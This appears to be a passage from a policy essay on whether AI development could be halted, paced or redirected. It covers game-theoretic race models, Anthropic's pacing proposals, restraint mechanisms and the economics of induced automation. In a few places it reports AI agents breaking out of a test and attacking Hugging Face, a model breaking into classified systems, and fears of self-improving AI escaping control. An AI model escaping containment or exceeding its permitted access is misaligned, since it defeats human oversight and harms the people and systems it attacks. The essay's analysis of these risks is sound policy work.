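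Supporters of a halt mostly accept this objection and treat it as a reason to hurry. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. They warn that control could become especially difficult once AI automates parts of AI research, because a model needs much less hardware to run than to train. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that this automation has begun. The supporters' evidence about chips therefore supports a halt that starts soon far better than one that starts in ten years. They say a later halt would be harder and riskier, and would restrict personal freedom more.

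### Why a government might hold back

Amodei argues that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Grace's answer is that a country may have no reason to race if the prize is its own destruction, and she uses a simple game to show when this is true. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. With probability *p*, building destroys everything, and both players lose ten units. Grace compares the cases where *p* is 0, ½ and 1. For any value of *p*, her numbers give one player these average payoffs:

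| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, which means *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, which means *p* is below 90%. So when the risk is below 45%, both players build whatever the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. When it is above 90%, neither builds. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back with no reason to cheat.

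Grace made up the numbers, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.9%, so even a fairly optimistic government would hold back if it knew that its rival would. But the 90% figure stays the same, because a government that expects its rival to build faces the same risk of destruction whatever it does, and so may as well compete. In this game, greater fear makes an agreement much more attractive but does little to restrain a government that thinks the other side is cheating, so inspection matters at least as much as fear.

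Grace also made a more detailed model in which AGI built without enough safety work had only a 7% chance of causing extinction, and the rival put all its effort into speed. The best strategy was still to go as slowly as possible and work on safety, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing. This was because half of the benefit of the safety work passed to the rival, so the result depends heavily on the rival using safety research it did not do itself.

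In practice, each government will act on the risk it believes it faces. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a state might gamble on superintelligence if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They think the evidence points to near-certain death, and that leaders who understood this would sign a treaty and help enforce it, by military force if necessary. They point out that North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them against its enemies. But a ban on superintelligence would forbid building it, and North Korea did build its weapons.

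Barnett, of Mechanize, agrees that much of this is a disagreement about facts. Commenting on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he argued that AI companies continue because they judge the risk of catastrophe worth taking, not because they are trapped in a race they would all prefer to leave. Their founders and staff would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else, so they already have a reason to weigh the risk. If he is right, supporters of a halt have to change people's estimates before any treaty can help.

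In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman raised probably the best objection to relying on governments' fear. He thinks the United States and China could each stop their own companies if they took the danger seriously, but that they would need much stronger conviction to do so while competing with each other. He also warned that if the United States paused alone, its lead would shrink, leaving it less time to spare for safety later. Leahy and Alfour address the second point by proposing an agreement whose obligations begin only when a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first. This protects the early signatories, but governments would still need the conviction Shulman describes.

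There are some signs of political support for banning superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to do so. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the threat to nuclear war and argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty. But when more than 70 members of the British parliament asked Andy Burnham to back the British bill, the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the United Nations later that month, leaders called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of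 the Future of Life Institute but said that the situation required practical solutions.

Miotti answers that political feeling can change. Nuclear non-proliferation once looked just as unlikely, he wrote in June, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His account of 2026 suggests that such warnings do have an effect. He reports that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the classified systems of the United States within hours, and that the Trump administration responded with an executive order on voluntary safety reviews, then used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models. The administration acted quickly once it saw the danger for itself, but its measures were meant to manage powerful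 AI and keep it from foreigners. American companies remained free to build more of it.

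## The case for slowing or redirecting AI

In 2026, some of the most prominent calls to slow AI came from Anthropic, which develops it. The company's leaders do not believe that anyone can stop the technology, but they want governments and rival developers to slow it down. Other writers would rather change the order in which inventions arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Neither proposal requires a permanent halt. Even if Harris is right that people will build superintelligence unless civilisation collapses, it matters whether they build it in 2028 or 2035, and what defences exist by then.

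### An option to pause

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the first of Anthropic's calls in June, in *When AI builds itself*, written for the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) could keep up. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors unaided. They wrote that AI could not yet do this but might learn to before most institutions were ready, and that people might then lose control of it.

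For a pause to be an option, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to join if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down or stopped. One company could stop immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly change who was in the lead.

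They compared the task to the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that large data centres are hard to hide only partly answers this. Inspectors can find a building full of chips by satellite, but the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

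The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree. The call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) questions the premise, citing the group's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that research is right, the main reason for a pause disappears, though smaller dangers such as cyberattacks remain.

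### From testing to a speed limit

Amodei's own June proposals, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, were milder. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted outside experts to test the largest ones for four kinds of risk, with the government able to block their release. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wanted to wait for evidence that they were needed.

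By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI progress itself, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had broken out during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar group could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

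He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies on the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Under pacing as he defines it, training continues, but developers take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said they agreed, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition for a deliberate pace, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Musk's support is only weak evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction, because it committed him to nothing.

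Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into principles for legislation on 30 November. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
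3. Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to block training goes well beyond his June proposal. It matters because a model can help build its successor even if no customer ever uses it.

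The waiting period is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer needs *T* days of work with its newest model to produce a better one, and must first wait *W* days. It can then produce 365 ÷ (*T* + *W*) generations a year:

| Work needed per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
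| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A two-week wait between generations of AI models has little effect while each generation takes months to develop. If AI shortened that work to a week, the same wait would reduce the number of generations by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would allow at most about four a year. In practice the delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with their previous model during the wait. They might also make a series of improvements too small to count as "significant" and trigger the wait.

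Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It moved staff to security work during the delay, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

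Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and in January he described the coming transition as "both turbulent and inevitable". Yet his fifth principle could produce a halt. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the law would forbid developers to train it for as long as nobody could make it safe enough. The Statement on Superintelligence starts from a prohibition, whereas Amodei would allow development by default and withdraw permission at each threshold.

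### Too weak or self-serving

Some safety researchers took Anthropic's 14 days as confirmation that pacing was inadequate. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, the law he proposes might be enough, but what his company has done so far falls well short.

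Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting a bill that would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but does not expect the same approach to work for superintelligence. More time and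 better inspection should help a great deal if Amodei is right. If he is wrong, they would only delay the same disaster, unless developers used the time to discover that they had to stop.

Other critics distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and says that nothing about its future is inevitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. This objection is weaker against outside evaluators and government testers, who would reduce Anthropic's control over its own work. The six-week delay also gives rivals a chance to catch up, though investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares were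 up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced it.

The proposals have made little progress in Congress. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reports growing doubts among Republicans about the industry's motives. Lawmakers disagree even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026). President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that "won't happen". The November essay initially met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

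The White House has nonetheless moved slightly toward Amodei's position. He notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they do not require one.

### Building the brakes

Harris said in 2016 that there was no brake to pull. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks people should build one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he distinguishes being able to restrain AI from deciding to do so. A government that doesn't believe it should slow AI today could still support chip monitoring, inspection and emergency powers, so that it could act if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

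He argues that anyone who opposes all restraint must either deny that humanity's survival could realistically depend on slowing down, or accept that in such a case "our plan is to die". This is a persuasive argument for having the option to slow down, but a less persuasive one for any particular way of doing it, because building the mechanism has drawbacks even if nobody uses it, and a government might use it for the wrong reasons.

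Carlsmith takes these problems seriously and lists several ways in which restraint could make matters worse:

- An international system might concentrate power and put AI development in too few hands.
- Democracies might slow down and let authoritarian governments overtake them.
- A badly designed restriction might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.
- Unused progress might build up during a slowdown, so that society faces a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Researchers call this an overhang.

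Measures against one of these dangers can increase another. Bringing more countries into a single system leaves fewer outsiders to overtake its members, but it gives more power to whoever runs the system.

He also distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", in which an institution approves new steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to design, because green-lighting might require an international body to see a new model's algorithms, which countries that don't trust each other will be reluctant to share. But if red-lighting lasts only a few years, the world will need a green-lighting system soon afterwards and may have to design it in a hurry.

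The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked what a pause would be for. Amodei says the same question made him doubt the calls for a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could use a pause to learn an enormous amount from current models, and the public could use the time to decide how it wants AI used. Carlsmith adds that alignment research will take time even if AI systems do most of it.

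This answer is a reason to begin a pause when models can teach researchers something but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, though nobody knows how long that period will last. It is also a reason to let safety researchers keep working with the newest models, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. However, a discovery about how to control a model can also make it more useful, so some safety work would speed up the progress that the pause was meant to slow.

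### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom gave a different answer in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast different technologies develop and which comes first. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, and he called this differential technological development. The strategy is compatible with his completion conjecture, because a vaccine that arrives before a man-made virus can save millions of lives even if both were certain to be invented eventually.

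In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". It would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters against disease and software provably free of certain bugs. He also wants this protection to be decentralised, so that people do not have to rely on one powerful government or company. Decentralisation avoids the first danger on Carlsmith's list. The programme does not need a treaty, because people want clean air and secure software anyway.

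Anthropic's Mythos model shows how changing the order can work. By April 2026 the model was extremely good at finding software flaws, which attackers could use to break in and defenders could repair. Anthropic declined to release it publicly and used it to search important software in a defensive effort called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Defenders learned of them before attackers had general access to an equally powerful tool.

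But defenders then had to repair the software, which became the slowest step instead of finding the flaws. If they could fix 250 flaws a week, 10,000 would take them 40 weeks. Amodei estimates that China is only six to twelve months behind the leading American companies, and that other American developers are closer still. Many of the flaws could therefore remain unfixed when someone else built a similar model. The head start was valuable, but it depended on Anthropic being ahead and choosing to hold the model back.

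Air filters are safer than Mythos in this respect because nobody can use them to start an epidemic. Improving a general model often helps both attackers and defenders. Dafoe's doubt about steering applies here too, since someone has to predict which invention will favour defence before it exists. Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Such a cut would need the kind of global control over chips that his decentralised defences avoid.

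### Institutions and resilience

Even if nobody slows AI research, people and organisations can limit how fast AI changes society. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to determine how fast most people experience change, even if AI systems start building their own successors.

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Favaro and Clark point out that even the most intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. Glasswing also fits this account, because AI found the flaws in weeks but people and organisations had to install the repairs.

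However, slow adoption by institutions delays many of AI's benefits without necessarily delaying its harms. A hospital may need years to adopt a new diagnostic system, while criminals can attack that hospital as soon as they have a capable model. This gap makes resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, more urgent.

Resilience also has a political advantage over pacing. In Grace's game, each government's decision to hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do, but a country that secures its hospitals and power stations benefits whether or not China or the United States slows down. How much this protects a country depends on the threat. Backups and spare equipment can get a hospital running again after a cyberattack, but they would not help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone.

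## How the value of automation leads to new inventions

Harris's first premise is that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving the machines that provide them. Economists have worked for almost a century on a more exact version of this idea called induced innovation, meaning invention directed at saving whatever input has become scarce or expensive. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when wages rise relative to the price of machinery, inventors look for ways to use less labour. If he was right, inventors respond more to the price of what a machine saves than to its general usefulness.

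The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a business wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on steel is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. High wages therefore give an inventor no special reason to save labour unless labour-saving ideas are easier to find.

From the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put Hicks's idea on a firmer footing with models of directed technical change. Companies in these models choose what to invent by comparing profits:

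profit from an invention = profit per user × number of users

A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on the value of inventions that make them more productive. If nurses become scarce, hospitals will pay more for equipment that makes each nurse more productive, but there will be fewer nurses to use it. Which effect is larger depends on how easily one input can replace another. In a 2010 paper, Acemoglu concluded that scarce labour encourages inventions that replace workers and can discourage inventions that make workers more productive.

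### When a machine is worth inventing

For automation the prediction is simpler. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, describe production as a list of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. A company automates a task when

wage ÷ worker's output as a fraction of the machine's > cost of the machine

Suppose a machine costs $60,000 a year and does exactly the work of one person, who earns $50,000. It works perfectly well, but nobody buys it. If the wage rises to $70,000, the machine saves $10,000 a year. Over 100,000 workplaces that comes to $1 billion a year, which is the most its makers can charge above cost. The prize also grows if engineers make the machine cheaper:

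| Yearly wage | Most the makers can charge above cost if the machine costs $60,000 a year | If it costs $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Nothing | $1 billion |
| $70,000 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| $80,000 | $2 billion | $4 billion |

A 14% wage rise, from $70,000 to $80,000, doubles the prize for the more expensive machine. Better engineering can take the place of a wage rise, since cutting the machine's cost to $40,000 creates a billion-dollar market at the old wage of $50,000. Harris relies mostly on better engineering, because he expects steady progress in hardware and software to make machines worth buying whatever happens to wages.

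### Buying machines that already exist

Harris needs evidence about inventing technology, as when an engineer designs a better tractor, but much of the best evidence is about adopting it, as when a farmer buys a tractor. The evidence on adoption comes from events that suddenly took workers away without changing the available machines.

From 1942, agreements with Mexico let American farmers hire temporary workers called braceros, eventually almost half a million a year. The United States ended the programme on the last day of 1964, hoping to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether ending it had this effect by comparing states according to the share of Mexicans in their seasonal farm workforce in 1955. Braceros had made up more than a fifth of that workforce in six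 states, including California and Texas, while other states had none.

If farmers had kept farming the same way, wages should have risen by about 12% in a state where braceros had been 30% of the workforce. If farmers had bought more equipment but kept their old methods and crops, wages should have risen by about 3%. Clemens and colleagues found no detectable rise in wages, and no rise in the number of Americans doing seasonal farm work.

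Mechanical tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could pick, but few growers had bought one. California's growers adopted them immediately after the braceros left. Growers in Ohio, where the end of the bracero programme had no effect on the workforce, did not switch. This evidence is suggestive and comes from one crop, though cotton and sugar beet show signs of the same pattern.

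The lack of a wage rise does not fit the simple example, in which nobody buys the machine until wages go up. Clemens and colleagues explain it with a model in which some farmers already use the machine and others still use hand labour. When workers leave, more farmers switch to the machine, which reduces the demand for labour and keeps wages where they were. A labour shortage can therefore spread automation even when wage statistics show no increase.

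The Mississippi flood of 1927 removed workers more suddenly. It broke the levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled many of the relief camps, where guards beat Black refugees and forced them to work, and many families left for Chicago and other northern cities. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded counties with dry ones in the same state, across 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it did not recover.

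By 1940 farms in the flooded counties had much more valuable machinery than farms in counties that had not flooded. Farmers replacing destroyed equipment with newer models probably doesn't explain the difference, because the value of machinery was only back to normal in 1930 and most of the growth came later. Hornbeck and Naidu also found little change in counties beside other large southern rivers that had not flooded. Their evidence is weaker for later decades, when many other things were changing in the South.

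Farmers could have bought machines for planting and cultivating cotton well before the 1930s, but southern planters hardly used them. Planters tried hard to keep their workers after the flood, and the value of their land did not rise when they mechanised. For them, machines were worth having only once cheap and often coerced labour had gone. A technology can therefore be useful and still have few buyers for decades. This makes Harris's premise less certain than it sounds, because he needs automation to be valuable compared with the alternatives.

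### Inventing new ones

Both American cases mainly show people adopting machines that already existed. However, *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Shmuel San, who found that innovation shifted towards crops that needed a lot of labour after the braceros left.

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied adoption and invention together. Middle-aged and younger people do most of the manual work in factories, so this labour becomes scarce as a workforce ages. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. They also predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before most factories had robots, because robots might affect who moves to a country.

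Countries that aged faster installed more robots. Between 1993 and 2014, a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio of older to younger workers was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three. Ageing accounted for about 35% of the difference between countries in robot adoption.

Faster-ageing countries also had a larger share of their patents in robotics. A difference in expected ageing of 20 percentage points, about the gap between Germany and the United States, was associated with 24% more robotics patents relative to all patents. This result is less robust than the one for adoption. When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for each country's total patents and the size of its manufacturing sector, the estimate based on birth rates fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant, though it held up among richer countries.

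Ageing encouraged robotics by making factory workers scarce, but it did not lead to more patents for computers, nanotechnology or medicines. This counts against treating automation as a single force that improves every intelligent machine. But the data end in 2015, when most industrial robots repeated programmed movements and needed little AI.

Hémous and colleagues have the best evidence on invention, because they followed individual companies. A company such as Siemens sells machines in many countries, so its incentive to invent depends on what its customers pay their workers. For each of 3,236 companies, they averaged wages across 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the company had taken out patents before 1995. They could compare companies based in the same country whose foreign customers paid different wages.

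To count inventions, they identified the technical categories in which patents often mention robots, numerical control and similar terms, then counted each company's patents in those categories from 1997 to 2011. When the wages of low-skilled workers rose by 1%, companies filed 2% to 5% more automation patents about two years later. The same companies' patents for other machinery showed no reliable response, whereas a general boom in invention would have raised both. A response of more than 1% also fits the example above, where the prize grows much faster than the wage.

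Germany's Hartz reforms provided a separate test. Between 2003 and 2005, they made low-paid workers cheaper to employ, which should have made automation less attractive. From 2005 to 2010, automation patents grew about 27% less at foreign companies with a tenth of their market exposure in Germany than at companies with none. The effect faded after 2010, either because it was temporary or because the financial crisis had disturbed the pattern. The reforms were meant to reduce unemployment, but they also changed what foreign engineers worked on. This is evidence against the view that inventions arrive in a fixed order whatever governments do.

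Hémous and colleagues also explain why invention matters more than adoption over long periods. Once every farm has a tomato harvester, a shortage of pickers cannot lead farms to buy more. Inventors can keep building on each other's work, so a temporary push can have lasting effects. When the researchers narrowed the wage gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers by 10% in a simulation, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points. More than half of this increase came from companies learning from other companies' inventions.

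None of this tests AI directly. The machines in the study mostly replace low-skilled workers and need graduates to program and maintain them, which is probably why automation patents fell when graduates' wages rose. Frontier models can do some of the graduates' work, such as writing software, so high graduate salaries might encourage AI just as high factory wages encourage robots. Hémous and colleagues leave this question to future research. Economists have shown that expensive labour leads to new machinery, and it is reasonable to infer, though not yet shown, that it also encourages AI.

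### Where the effort would go during a halt

A halt to AI would not make workers cheaper, so businesses would still want to save labour, but they would have to do it with other inventions. Suppose an AI system can do the $70,000 job for $20,000 a year. While it is on sale, nobody will pay $60,000 for a conventional machine that does the same work. If a government bans the AI system, the conventional machine again saves $10,000 compared with a worker, and its makers regain their billion-dollar market. A halt would therefore make it more profitable to improve conventional software, machinery and robotics for every job that AI would otherwise have done more cheaply.

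Inventors have changed direction in this way before. When the American Civil War cut Britain's supply of American cotton, manufacturers turned to Indian cotton, which needed different machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe research by the economist W. Walker Hanlon showing that patents for textile machinery rose quickly. Higher fuel prices led companies in the car industry to invent more clean technology and less of the polluting kind, according to an earlier study that Hémous and colleagues build on.

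These cases support the third option that Harris leaves out, since people slowed or gave up one line of work and carried on inventing. But neither case involved a ban on research, and neither shows that the total amount of invention would stay the same. How much other fields would slow down depends on how much they rely on AI. Effort also might not go where it does the most good. A programmer who loses a job at a frontier company might design better medical software or help an advertising company save on staff.

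Some inventors would build AI systems that only just comply with the ban. Suppose one such system can do the same job for $25,000 a year. It saves $45,000 at each workplace, so its makers can charge up to $4.5 billion a year above cost, compared with $1 billion for the conventional machine. Companies would have a strong reason to make their systems as capable as the law allowed, and to pay lawyers and lobbyists to move the legal limit.

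What people invented would depend on how the law limited AI research. A compute cap would make computing operations scarce, and by Hicks's argument, researchers would then look for methods that need fewer of them. A ban on general systems would encourage companies to add one narrow function after another to the same product. Robotics could also lead towards general systems. A robot that cleans one factory floor can follow a fixed routine, but one that can clean any house has to understand unfamiliar rooms and spoken requests. Its makers might do a good deal of research towards general AI without calling it that.

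A government could reduce this pressure with a tax as well as inspections. In the example, a yearly tax of $35,000 on each permitted AI system would raise its cost to $60,000, the same as that of the conventional machine. Inventors would then gain nothing by working near the limit. The tax would also make businesses pay more for AI that the government considered safe, so it would add to the cost of the halt.

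### What the incentive cannot do

High wages do not guarantee that anyone can build a machine to replace workers. When the braceros left, growers of strawberries, asparagus and lettuce wanted to save labour as much as tomato growers did, but they had no comparable harvester to buy. Clemens and colleagues tracked six crops without one, and in five of them production fell sharply in the affected states and stayed low. Even the tomato harvester did not suit the delicate varieties that people eat fresh.

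The same could happen under a halt. If some jobs need an AI system that can handle almost any task, conventional software may never do them cheaply, however much businesses are willing to pay. People would keep doing those jobs, or customers would get less of the service. This partly supports the claim by Mechanize's founders that tools for assisting workers cannot satisfy the demand to replace them. Their argument implies that the pressure to lift a halt would last, but it would not be enough on its own to produce a legal substitute for the banned AI.

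Inventors also receive only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers, as competitors copied new products and prices fell. If the makers of the machine in the example kept the same share of the $1 billion, they would earn $22 million a year.

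This weakens the inference that people will build something because it is valuable. A cure for a disease may be worth a great deal to humanity and still earn its inventors too little to justify the work, which may help explain why useful vaccines and drugs sometimes go undeveloped for decades. The objection is weaker against Harris's claim about AI, because a small share of an enormous sum is still a large reward. If AI produced $5 trillion of value a year, 2.2% would be $110 billion. A company that expected to stay ahead of its rivals could hope to keep more than the average share.

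Nordhaus's estimate also suggests that, if AI's benefits followed the usual pattern, AI's customers would lose far more from a halt than the companies that sell it. The companies' lost profits would therefore greatly understate the total loss. Those profits are also a poor measure of the harm a halt might prevent, since companies rarely pay for all the harm their products do to other people.

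## What companies and states gain from better AI

AI developers hope to sell a substitute for labour, which is the largest cost in the world economy. Multiplying two published figures gives a rough idea of the size of this market:

world labour income = world output × labour's share of output

The International Monetary Fund projected in its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* that the world would produce $126.3 trillion of goods and services in 2026. Workers received 52.6% of world output in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. This share comes from an International Labour Organization series that includes employers' social contributions and the labour income of the self-employed as well as wages, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). If the share stays the same, people will earn about $66.4 trillion for their work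 in 2026.

The table shows the yearly value of automating 1% or 10% of that work. For illustration, it assumes that AI costs a fifth as much as the people it replaces and that its makers keep 2.2% of the saving, the share Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept.

| Share of paid work automated | What people earn for it now | Saving | Makers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $664 billion | $531 billion | $12 billion |
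| 10% | $6.6 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $117 billion |

The true value could be lower, because competition from cheap AI would probably reduce wages, and replacing workers would then save less. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out work that is too expensive for anyone to pay for today, such as privately tutoring every child.

Automation brings governments economic growth and tax revenue. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices, so a government that halted AI now would do so in a weak economy. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and they fear falling behind a rival, the way Japan fell behind before Perry's ships arrived.

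### Ordinary jobs or research

The heads of AI companies often say that AI's main benefit will be faster science. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, disputed this in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that fully automating research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they think automating ordinary work would be worth much more.

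Erdil and Barnett begin with how much R&D has contributed to growth in the United States, where output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By official estimates, privately funded R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this. They add about the same again for public research, which brings the total to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

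In the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, which they think is probably around five times the effect of 10% more R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They argue that a developer who wants to produce the most economic value should automate the work that employers spend the most on. Companies also have a reason to prefer automating ordinary work, because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

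Research jobs may not be easier to automate than other jobs, even though they seem to consist mostly of thinking. Erdil and Barnett looked at an official American list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve tasks such as preparing tissue samples or handling toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett expect that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

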